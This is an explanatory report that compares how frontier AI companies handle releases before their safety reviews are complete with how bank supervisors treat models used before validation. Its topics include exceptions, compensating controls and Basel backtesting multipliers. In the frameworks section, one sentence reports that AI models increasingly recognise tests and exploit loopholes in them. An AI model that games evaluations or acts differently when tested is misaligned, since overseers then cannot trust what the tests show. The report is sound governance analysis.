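# Exceptions and conditional approvals in frontier AI model releases

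## What a safety review covers and what counts as an exception

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new one to the public, it normally tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and publishes a report on both. Much of this work follows the companies' own rules, though laws in Europe and the United States now cover part of it. In 2025 and 2026, several companies released models before finishing this work.

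A *release exception* is a release that goes ahead even though the company has left unfinished, omitted or replaced a step that its own rules or public promises require first. A *conditional approval* is permission to use or release a model on stated conditions, such as a limit on who may use it or a deadline for staff to finish the outstanding tests. Both terms assume that the work normally follows a set order.

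### From training to the system card

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and can take months. Engineers save copies of the model during training, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. Some copies differ in more than age. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Towards the end of training, the developer chooses one checkpoint as its release candidate. Training can continue after that choice, so the model that customers get may differ from the candidate.

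The dangerous-capability tests come next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides them into two kinds. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers, and each has a preset score that indicates possible danger. "Deep dives" are slower and may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. For biological weapons, the questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

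If the tests point to a dangerous ability, the company builds safeguards and tests those too. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, or limit access to vetted customers. Under OpenAI's framework, staff must list the ways harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and say how they will measure whether the safeguard works.

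Someone must then approve the release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the equivalent judgement to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. At both companies, the people who approve the risk work for the company that wants to sell the model.

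After release, people use the *served version*, which is the exact model together with its filters, instructions and settings at a given time. The filters can matter as much as the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strict safeguards and Mythos only to vetted users with looser ones. A test result for one therefore applies only partly to the other, and Anthropic states throughout its card which one it tested.

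The last stage is the *system card*, which some companies call a model card. In it, a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages and covers, among other things, biological and cyber risks, resistance to misuse, and signs that the model deceives its users or works around restrictions. The timing of these reports has not been fixed. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" but gave no date. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, OpenAI commits to publishing details when a model launches.

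Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for risk assessment on various checkpoints before and after deployment, and OpenAI starts on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to need them. But both companies' rules require capability tests before the general release of a new frontier model, and safeguards before releasing a model with dangerous abilities.

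### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. A *capability threshold* is a level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If a model reaches that level, the company must have those safeguards in place before going further.

The wording of OpenAI's thresholds for biology determines what the company must do. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model. The "Critical" threshold covers, for instance, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting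 further development until it has specified adequate protections. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an earlier alert below each, so that a model does not cross a threshold unnoticed between assessments.

Tests do not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies had the same difficulty with biological weapons in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

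The idea of such frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of eight voluntary commitments, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they could not keep risks below them, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

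The Seoul text sets no deadline for a company to publish the tests of a particular model. It also contains no procedure for releasing a model whose assessment is still running, so a company in that position has no agreed way to depart from its promise short of breaking it.

Compliance was partial from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Six of the sixteen original signers, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, are not on the list. Nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting a release, and nine specified when tests should take place.

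The wording of these documents is a further problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. Their more telling complaint is that the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Such phrases make it hard to establish whether a company followed its own rules.

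Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes an overall Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release, although the policy still calls for a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) judged honesty about constraints better than commitments that a company will not follow, but they feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company with fewer firm duties before release can also be caught making an exception less often, which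 does not by itself make its models safer.

### Four ways a review can be incomplete

Complaints that a company released a model "without safety testing" can refer to four quite different situations.

A test may be unfinished when a model is released. Suppose a company plans a six-week laboratory study of whether its model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, but releases the model to the public in week four. Nobody, including the company, would yet know whether the model gives that help.

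The company may also finish its tests but release the model before publishing the results. For example, it might complete the last test on 1 March, release the model on 3 March and post the system card on 20 April. The decision-makers had the evidence they needed, but no one else could check it for mistakes in the first weeks that people used the model.

A company may also test something other than the model it releases. For example, it might test a January checkpoint, train it for another month on programming tasks, and release the February checkpoint on the strength of the January results. Some mismatches are deliberate and sensible, as when testers use a version that does not refuse requests to find the upper limit of its abilities. Frameworks also allow companies to rely on earlier work. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model has become materially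 more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures on models it derives from one that stayed below the High threshold. A mismatch matters if the released version could be more dangerous than the tested one, as it could be in the example, at least in cyber-attack skills.

Last, a required safeguard may not be in place. For example, a company might find that its model has crossed the biological threshold and release it two weeks before the filter that its framework requires is ready. This case differs from the others because the company already has evidence of the risk.

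When a model is available without a system card, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are unfinished or just unpublished. The documents that would show which stay within the company. At OpenAI, the capability results go to the Safety Advisory Group, employees may ask for a summary, and the public gets a version that the company may shorten or redact. Even when a card does appear, readers cannot tell whether staff ran some of the tests after launch unless the company dates them. A company's statement that it finished testing in time is some evidence, since a false statement would carry legal and reputational risk, but the company also has the most to lose from admitting otherwise. Dated results that name the checkpoint would be better evidence, as would confirmation from an outside evaluator who had access before release.

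Whether testing is finished is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's advisory group can accept the automated tests as sufficient or ask for a deep dive, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both truthfully report that their testing was complete.

### Exception, breach and gap

How a company handles a missing step matters as much as which step is missing. If a rule applied, setting it aside openly is an *exception* in the strict sense, and setting it aside without acknowledgement is a *breach*. If no rule applied, there is a *gap*, and the company broke no promise, even if the release was unwise.

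Some frameworks provide for exceptions in advance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or making the monitoring more sensitive, but only if these gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one. This is a conditional approval with named approvers and a fallback, but no deadline. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's, and it must acknowledge the change publicly.

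Companies can also leave gaps in their review requirements on purpose. In a footnote, Google DeepMind allows some low-risk external deployments, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, without the usual capability assessment. The responsible body within the company must find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model has crossed a threshold. Skipping the assessment on those terms is not an exception, because the company's rules do not require an assessment in that case. Skipping it without that finding would be a breach.

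The lines between an exception, a breach and a gap are easy to dispute, partly because the companies interpret their own rules. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. A critic may call something a breach when the company reads the same sentence as leaving a gap. Anthropic has committed to tracking and reporting notable departures from the protections it has described, but generally only in its next Risk Report, which may be months away. Until that report is published, outsiders cannot tell an exception from a breach.

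A company can also change the rule. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, and both companies publish the new text, but a fair judgement of any release has to use the version in force on the release date. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. After such a change, a release that would have breached the old commitment may count only as a gap.

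Banks are a useful comparison because they have faced the same problem for longer. They sometimes need a model before it has gone through *validation*, a critical check by people independent of its developers that it works as intended and that its limits are known. Bank supervisors have long had written guidance on what a bank should do until validation is complete.

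## How bank supervisors treat models used before validation

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on existing loans. A faulty model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices, so supervisors examine how banks validate their models. Three agencies share this work in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks.

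### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on models, usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, with technical changes, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Under this guidance, validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. They should do more work before first use if the model poses more risk. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. If the flaws are too severe to fix within the model's basic design, the bank should reject it.

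Sometimes a bank cannot do the necessary checks before using a model. The guidance gives a shortage of data as an example. A model for a new kind of loan, for instance, has no repayment history to compare its forecasts with. In such cases, staff should document the missing checks and report them to the model's users and senior management. They should also add *compensating controls*, which are measures that reduce risk while a required check is missing.

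A separate clause allows temporary exceptions, granted by the risk-control staff who also manage validation and can restrict a model's use. The clause does not require any particular reason for an exception, but the regulators wanted other controls on this power, such as timelines for completing the validation and limits on how the bank uses the model in the meantime.

The FDIC text gives no maximum period and no limit on renewals, so a bank could set a deadline of six weeks or two years. It relies on other people in the bank to notice abuse. Internal auditors should test whether validations happen on time and whether models with weak validation have suitable controls, and the bank's model inventory should list any exceptions to policy. Banks should also validate material changes and list separately any variant that needs its own validation, which limits how far they can rely on tests of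 an earlier version.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC issued it to its own banks as Bulletin 2026-13. Under the new guidance, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", may make earlier use necessary. Sound practice is then to pay greater attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, to inform the relevant stakeholders of them, and to choose appropriate controls, such as limits on use and closer monitoring.

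| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before first use | Expected, in proportion to the risk | "Generally occurs" before first use |
| Grounds for earlier use | Lack of data or other limitations; temporary exceptions need no stated ground | Certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Who may grant an exception | Risk-control staff | Nobody named |
| Deadline for finishing | Timelines, as a control on temporary exceptions | None mentioned |
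| Limits on use | A control on temporary exceptions | One possible control |
| Who must know | Users, senior management and other relevant parties | "Relevant stakeholders" |
| Model with significant flaws | No use, or very tight constraints, until resolved | Corrective action "may be warranted" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and practical constraints |
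| Record of exceptions | Entry in the model inventory | Documentation can help staff track them |
| Internal audit | Tests whether validations are timely and controls cover any weaknesses | Evaluates whether practices are rigorous and staff follow policy |

The most serious loss is the deadline. The phrase "before validation is completed" implies that validation will eventually be finished, but the new text does not call for a date. Without one, temporary use of an unvalidated model can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The loss of a named approver matters less, because the new guidance still favours clear responsibility for each stage of a model's life, and a bank can give its control staff the power to approve such use, as before.

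The grounds for early use have changed less than they may seem to. Under the 2011 exception clause, control staff could already approve a model because the business was in a hurry, though they were then supposed to set timelines and limits. The 2026 guidance makes the commercial reason explicit and leaves out the timelines. Unlike lack of data, which is a fact about the model, urgency depends partly on what the bank wants, and a business unit can nearly always claim it.

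The guidance on reporting has also become vaguer. The advice to pay greater attention to a model's limitations closely follows a 2011 passage about models that staff could not test fully, for example because they lacked data. That passage required senior management to be "fully informed" of the limitations. The new text refers instead to relevant stakeholders and leaves each bank to decide whether these include senior managers.

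There is a reasonable case for a looser text. The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry, and they want banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. Reviewing every minor model annually takes time that validators could spend on a dangerous one. That is a reason for fewer routine reviews, but not for omitting a deadline to validate an important model that is already in use.

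### Legal force and the exclusion of generative AI

The 2026 text sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Under a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot object just because a bank has set no validation deadline. The examiner could object if the bank relied on an unvalidated model in a way that threatened its finances, but by then the problem might be larger and harder to correct.

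This is part of a wider dispute about how readily examiners should criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for such criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies explain that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older machine learning models, such as those that score loan applications, remain covered. A bank that wants to use a chatbot before validating it must rely on its own risk management to decide which controls are appropriate.

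Regulators have begun to fill this gap. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By June, regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The OCC (2026) has also given examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on testing, performance monitoring and extensions to model risk management.

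This report uses the banking rules only as a comparison, since they do not govern frontier AI releases. The rules deal mainly with a bank's losses from its own use of a model, whereas AI companies test for harm to the public. A bank can often limit its losses by applying a model to a smaller portfolio, but an AI company has less control over what happens once other people start using its model.

### Stricter rules in Britain and elsewhere

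Britain has kept more of the structure that the American agencies dropped. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, covers banks and some other firms that have approval to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion they must hold against losses. The authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) show that it amended one introductory paragraph of *SS1/23* in April 2026 and did not change the clauses on exceptions.

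Those clauses are in Principle 5 of the statement, which the rulebook reproduces under the title *Model risk management principles for banks*. Unlike the American agencies, the Prudential Regulation Authority defines an exception. A bank makes one when it uses an unapproved or unvalidated model, uses a model outside its intended purpose, or keeps using a model that persistently misses its performance targets or whose forecasts have not matched what happened.

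A bank should decide in advance which exceptions it would allow for its important models and have a formally approved procedure for handling them. Exceptions that allow a model to be used should be temporary and have the support of senior management. The bank should also adjust the model's output, for example by adding a margin to the losses it predicts. It should promptly tell the model's owners, users and validators, as well as senior managers, about any exception. The board should include exceptions in its measures of how much model risk the bank will accept.

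When validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should consider strict controls or a ban on particular uses, and track the repairs in its model inventory. No fixed time limit applies, but banks should set triggers so that prolonged reliance on an adjustment leads to validation and repair. They should also ask whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that the model's design is flawed. The authority applies its principles to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology, so it does not exclude generative AI as a category.

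The Central Bank of the UAE is stricter about when validation happens. The institutions it supervises "must" validate each model before implementing it and specify in advance how long each step will take. After a further independent validation, a committee may allow a temporary adjustment while staff draw up a repair plan, but it must justify the decision thoroughly.

British and EU banks need their supervisor's permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. In the EU, the Capital Requirements Regulation also requires prior permission for material changes to an existing model. A bank's own staff cannot grant an exception, however urgent the need. Until the supervisor agrees, the bank has to calculate its capital by another permitted method.

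### The fields of an exception register

An *exception register* is a record of every model that a bank uses outside its normal rules, with the reason, approver, controls and expiry date. The American and British guidance places most of this information in the inventory of all the bank's models and does not call for a separate register. Keeping a separate register is an industry practice that lets a manager see all the exceptions together.

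Two sets of instructions for examiners give more detail on what such records should contain. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021) was the agency's handbook for examiners until the OCC withdrew it in April 2026. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management Core Analysis Procedures* (2025) is based on the 2011 guidance.

Suppose that a bank takes over a smaller lender and must estimate losses on the lender's mortgages before its validators have finished. Its entry might look like this:

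| Field | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mortgage loss model, version 2.1 | OCC handbook: identifier and version |
| Use | Loss estimates for the acquired mortgages only | FDIC guidance: purpose, usage and restrictions |
| Missing step | Comparison of forecasts with past losses | FDIC guidance: list of exceptions to policy; the exact test is industry practice |
| Reason | Takeover completes on 1 July, but full loan records arrive in August | FDIC procedures: reasons for validation delays |
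| Approver | Head of model risk, with the chief risk officer's agreement | Official texts assign the power; a separate field is industry practice |
| Controls | 15 per cent added to estimated losses; weekly checks | OCC handbook: restrictions and other controls |
| Expiry | 30 September | Official texts ask for a planned validation date; a date on which permission lapses is industry practice |
| Renewals | None | Industry practice |
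| Status | Open; data review complete | OCC handbook: validation and issue status |

The entry for the missing step needs to be specific, because "validation incomplete" could mean that a report has not been signed or that nobody has tested the model's forecasts.

Official texts differ on who gives approval. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff grant temporary exceptions. The OCC handbook describes provisional approval by senior management or the board while staff resolve an exception or other issue. In both cases, someone other than the developer decides, although everyone involved still works for the bank.

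The expiry date and the number of renewals keep an exception temporary, but they are the fields with the least official support. If a planned validation date passes, staff can enter a later one and keep using the model, whereas if permission expires, they have to stop or ask again. Counting renewals makes it hard to miss that three three-month extensions, which may each look modest, add nine months of unvalidated use.

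The 2011 guidance recommended that banks maintain a model inventory and suggested its contents. Since 2026, the Federal Reserve has instead described a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice and asked only that it contain enough information to understand the risks. So whether a US bank records most of the fields above now depends on custom and the bank's own policy.

A complete entry can still record a bad decision. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan's managers approved a risk model before all the work was done, and attaching conditions to the approval did not ensure that staff met them.

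### What examiners look for

Bank examiners, unlike outsiders judging an AI release, can ask for internal records to find out whether a test is unfinished or only its report is late. Under the OCC handbook, they checked whether reports to management covered models with temporary exemptions or provisional approvals, models with overdue validations, and models in use without any validation. If a bank had used a model before fully validating it, examiners assessed the bank's compensating controls. They also read board minutes for signs that directors understood the risk and had challenged management about it.

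The FDIC procedures focus on whether the bank's decisions match its records. Examiners compare validations with the established schedule, ask why any were delayed, and check whether staff reported the delay to senior management. A model that passed "with conditions" should have specific conditions for its use. If a model failed but remains in use, examiners ask why. They also check whether anyone reduced the severity of a finding so that a model could pass, and whether a validator or another independent person confirmed each fix. The bank also needs to explain why any model it uses is missing from its inventory.

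Neither set of instructions treats repeated extensions as a separate offence. Examiners would find them through overdue validations and repeat findings. The FDIC asks whether a bank imposes consequences when staff fail to fix a problem in time, and notes that the problem's severity rating may then rise. One extension because data arrived late may be reasonable, but several for the same reason suggest that the bank has too few validators or that managers are content to keep using the model as it is.

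The FDIC told examiners not to criticize a bank with only a few simple, low-risk models for omitting some of these practices, particularly if the omission did not weaken its risk management. Since April 2026, examiners cannot criticize the larger banks for an overdue validation alone, though they can still ask about it.

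## Compensating controls for a bank model that has not been validated

A bank that uses a model before validating it does not yet know how wrong the model might be. Compensating controls limit the damage an error can do until the validators have finished, but they do not reduce that uncertainty.

### An invented lending model

In this invented example, a bank builds a model to decide who gets a new kind of loan. The model predicts that 2 per cent of borrowers will default within a year. With no repayment history to check this against, the validators think the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses 60 per cent of the loan.

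If the bank lends $1 billion, the model implies losses of $12 million (2 per cent of $1 billion, times 60 per cent). At a default rate of 5 per cent, the bank would lose $30 million, or $18 million more than it planned for. If it caps lending at $50 million, the same error would add $0.9 million to its losses.

A *cap on exposure* reduces the loss, whatever the cause of the error. Even if every borrower defaulted and repaid nothing, the bank could lose no more than the $50 million it had lent. The bank gives up the profit on the other $950 million of loans, which gives managers a reason to finish the validation but also to press for a higher cap.

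A *restriction to certain uses or customers* makes staff less likely to apply the model where it has little supporting data. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the range of data behind a model its "operating boundaries" and tells banks to assume that using the model beyond them adds risk. If the developers used only records of salaried customers, for instance, the bank could exclude self-employed applicants. This restriction would not help if the model were also wrong about salaried applicants.

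An *expiry date* limits how long an error can continue. By itself, it is weak protection in lending, because the bank could lend the whole $1 billion before that date.

### Correcting and checking the output

With a *conservative adjustment*, the bank assumes a worse result than the model predicts. It might plan for 4 per cent of the capped loans to default and set aside $1.2 million for losses, instead of $0.6 million. If 5 per cent defaulted, the bank would lose $1.5 million and fall short by $0.3 million instead of $0.9 million. The larger reserve makes the bank less likely to run short when loans default, though it does not prevent defaults.

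An adjustment can look cautious but offer little protection. The FDIC text of the 2011 guidance gives the example of picking an extreme value from the model's own range of forecasts, which may not help much if the range is wrong. It also warns that users may start to discount a model's results if adjustments are excessive. In Britain, banks should show decision-makers the results with and without the adjustment, and set criteria for when to reduce or remove it.

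Running a *simpler model in parallel* can expose coding mistakes and faulty assumptions. The bank might keep a table of default rates on its older loans, grouped by income and existing debt. If the table suggested a default rate of 4.5 per cent for the same borrowers, staff should find out why before lending more. A difference does not prove that the new model is wrong, since the older loans may not be comparable. The FDIC text cautions that agreement can also mislead. If both forecasts rest on years of low unemployment, both could be too low.

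*Human review* is best at catching odd individual decisions, such as a loan approved because someone typed an extra zero in the applicant's income. It is poor at catching an error in the average, because among 100 approved applicants the difference between 2 and 5 per cent is three people, and nothing on their forms may set them apart. Reviewers' decisions can still provide evidence about the model. The 2011 guidance asked banks to track overrides, cases where staff change or ignore a model's result. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often mean the model needs revision.

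### How long a monitoring trigger takes to work

*Closer monitoring* reduces the time an error goes unnoticed. It needs a trigger, a result at which the bank must stop using the model; otherwise the bank is only observing. Monitoring is difficult because defaults take time to appear.

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans of $50,000 each on the first day, which uses up the $50 million cap. Borrowers who default stop paying at a steady rate through the year, and the bank records each default three months after the payments stop. It therefore records no defaults for the first three months, whether the model is right or wrong. After that, it should record about 1.7 a month if the true rate is 2 per cent and 4.2 a month if it is 5 per cent.

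A trigger of two or three defaults would often stop a sound model because of bad luck. The table therefore uses the lowest trigger that would be reached no more than 5 per cent of the time if the forecast were correct.

| Check at the end of | Defaults expected if the rate is 2% | Defaults expected if the rate is 5% | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm at 2% | Chance of detecting a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
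| Month 4 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 | 3% | 40% |
| Month 5 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8 | 2% | 59% |
| Month 6 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10 | 3% | 80% |
| Month 7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 12 | 4% | 90% |
| Month 9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 16 | 5% | 98% |

The bank has to wait seven months for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the error. Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the month-seven check would miss the error about 70 per cent of the time, although the extra loss would be only $0.3 million. These percentages are for a single check, so a bank that checked every month would have more false alarms. They also assume that borrowers default independently, which is not the case in a recession.

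The cap limits losses but delays the trigger, because fewer loans provide less evidence of an error. With a cap of $10 million, the bank would make only 200 loans and need almost two years to have the same 90 per cent chance of detecting the error, assuming that borrowers kept defaulting at the same rate. Without a cap, it would make 20,000 loans and could detect the error by the end of month four, but it would already have lent the $1 billion, which stopping new loans would not recover.

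The FDIC text recommends "early warning" measures that start very soon after a bank introduces a model, alongside the slower comparison with actual results. For example, a lender could get evidence within weeks by counting borrowers who miss their first payment, though some of them would catch up later.

### The Basel multiplier for market-risk models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, has a rule that tightens a control by set amounts as evidence against a model builds up. The rule covers market-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading when prices move. It applies to models that supervisors have already approved, not to unvalidated ones, but it addresses a similar doubt about whether a model is accurate.

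Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank back-tests its model by comparing each day's trading result with the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100, according to the model. If the model is accurate, the bank should have two or three larger losses over 250 trading days, about a year. The Basel text calls each of these an "exception", but "overshoot" is clearer because the statistical term is unrelated to exceptions to a bank's rules.

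The number of overshoots determines the multiplier a bank applies to its average measure of risk over the previous 60 days when it calculates its required capital. The United States still has an older scale, which the OCC applies to national banks.

| Overshoots in 250 days | Zone | Basel multiplier | US multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 3.50 |
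| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The zones come from Basel. The two scales apply to different measures of risk, so the higher American multipliers do not mean that banks there must hold twice as much capital. On both scales, the multiplier rises by a third from bottom to top.

For example, if a bank's average measure is $100 million, this part of its Basel requirement is $150 million with four overshoots, $170 million with five and $200 million with ten. In the red zone, the supervisor may instead forbid the bank to use the model. A day counts as an overshoot if the bank cannot calculate its result or its forecast for that day, so losing data cannot improve the bank's record.

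The increases are gradual because the evidence is ambiguous. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* reports that an accurate model has a 10.8 per cent chance of producing five or more overshoots in 250 days. A model that forecasts losses too low, so that actual losses exceed the forecast on three days in 100 instead of one, has a 12.8 per cent chance of producing fewer than five. If supervisors waited for ten overshoots before acting, they would almost never penalise an accurate model, but they would miss the faulty one 77.9 per cent of the time. No single threshold keeps both kinds of mistake rare, so the Committee decided against using one.

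The size of the increase is also based on how far the forecast falls short. Five overshoots in 250 days means that losses exceeded the forecast on 2 per cent of days instead of the intended 1 per cent. If trading results followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), the bank would have to raise its forecast loss by about 13 per cent to return to the intended standard, and 1.70 is about 13 per cent more than 1.50. When it set the steps, the Committee took into account that real markets produce extreme losses more often than the bell curve implies.

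The current Basel version took effect on 1 January 2023, but it binds banks only where national law has adopted it. Canada and Japan have adopted it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The EU is due to apply its version from January 2027, and the Commission expects Britain to apply the rules on internal models from 2028. American regulators proposed new rules in March 2026 without a clear starting date. The Federal Reserve Board is due to vote on final bank capital rules on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* by the investment writer Gayed (2026). The final rules would end the older American scale only if they include the market-risk part of the proposal.

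This method depends on frequent results. Trading gives a bank about 250 results a year, whereas the lender in the example waits months for a handful of defaults. Back-testing does not work for very rare events. The Basel Committee (2020) accepts that models of default losses so large that a bank should exceed them in only one year in 1,000 cannot be validated directly. Banks must rely more on indirect methods, such as working through extreme scenarios, including some worse than any in the historical record.

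### Four tests of a control

A bank can list several controls and still have little protection. Four tests help identify the useful ones. The same tests apply equally to the extra safeguards AI companies add when capability evaluations are inconclusive.

A control should address the missing check. The lender has not compared its forecast with actual defaults, so it needs a control that limits the damage from a wrong forecast. A security review of the computers that run the model might be worth doing, but it would not limit the losses if the default rate turned out to be 5 per cent.

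A control should also *work even if the unvalidated model is wrong*. Suppose the bank replaced its $50 million cap with a rule that predicted losses must not exceed $0.6 million. At a predicted default rate of 2 per cent, both rules allow the same amount of lending. But if a coding error reduced the predicted rate to 0.5 per cent, the new rule would allow $200 million of loans. Lending only to applicants whom the model rates as safe has the same flaw. The Basel Committee avoids this flaw in its rules for trading desks, the separate teams within a bank's trading business. A desk with more than 12 overshoots in a year must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard method instead of the bank's own model.

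The bank needs to have tested the control. If the monitoring system did not receive records from the department that handles unpaid loans, it would show very few defaults, and managers might take this as good news. Staff could find the fault by entering dummy defaults and checking whether the alarm went off.

Testing can show that a control is too strict as well as too lenient. Basel rules require another check on trading desks, which compares the daily profits and losses implied by the risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems. Desks that do badly must stop using the model to calculate capital. The European Commission found that several desks struggled to pass even where the model was not necessarily at fault, and it decided that EU banks should use the check only for monitoring during a three-year period. It was also concerned about competition, because other jurisdictions had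 already softened the check. According to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026), the change takes effect in January 2027 if the European Parliament and the Council do not object.

Finally, *someone must be able to enforce the control*. The lending cap would fail this test if it existed only in a policy document, or if a head of lending whose bonus depended on the amount lent could raise it alone. The people who use a model are poorly placed to police it because, according to the FDIC text, they are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A low default forecast, for example, lets the lending team make more loans. The cap would be stronger if the loan software rejected any loan above it and only the risk-control staff could change the setting. The American market-risk rule gives the bank even less discretion. Each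 quarter, the bank must count its overshoots and apply the multiplier in the table, unless the OCC tells it in writing to do otherwise.

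## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model, approved with work outstanding

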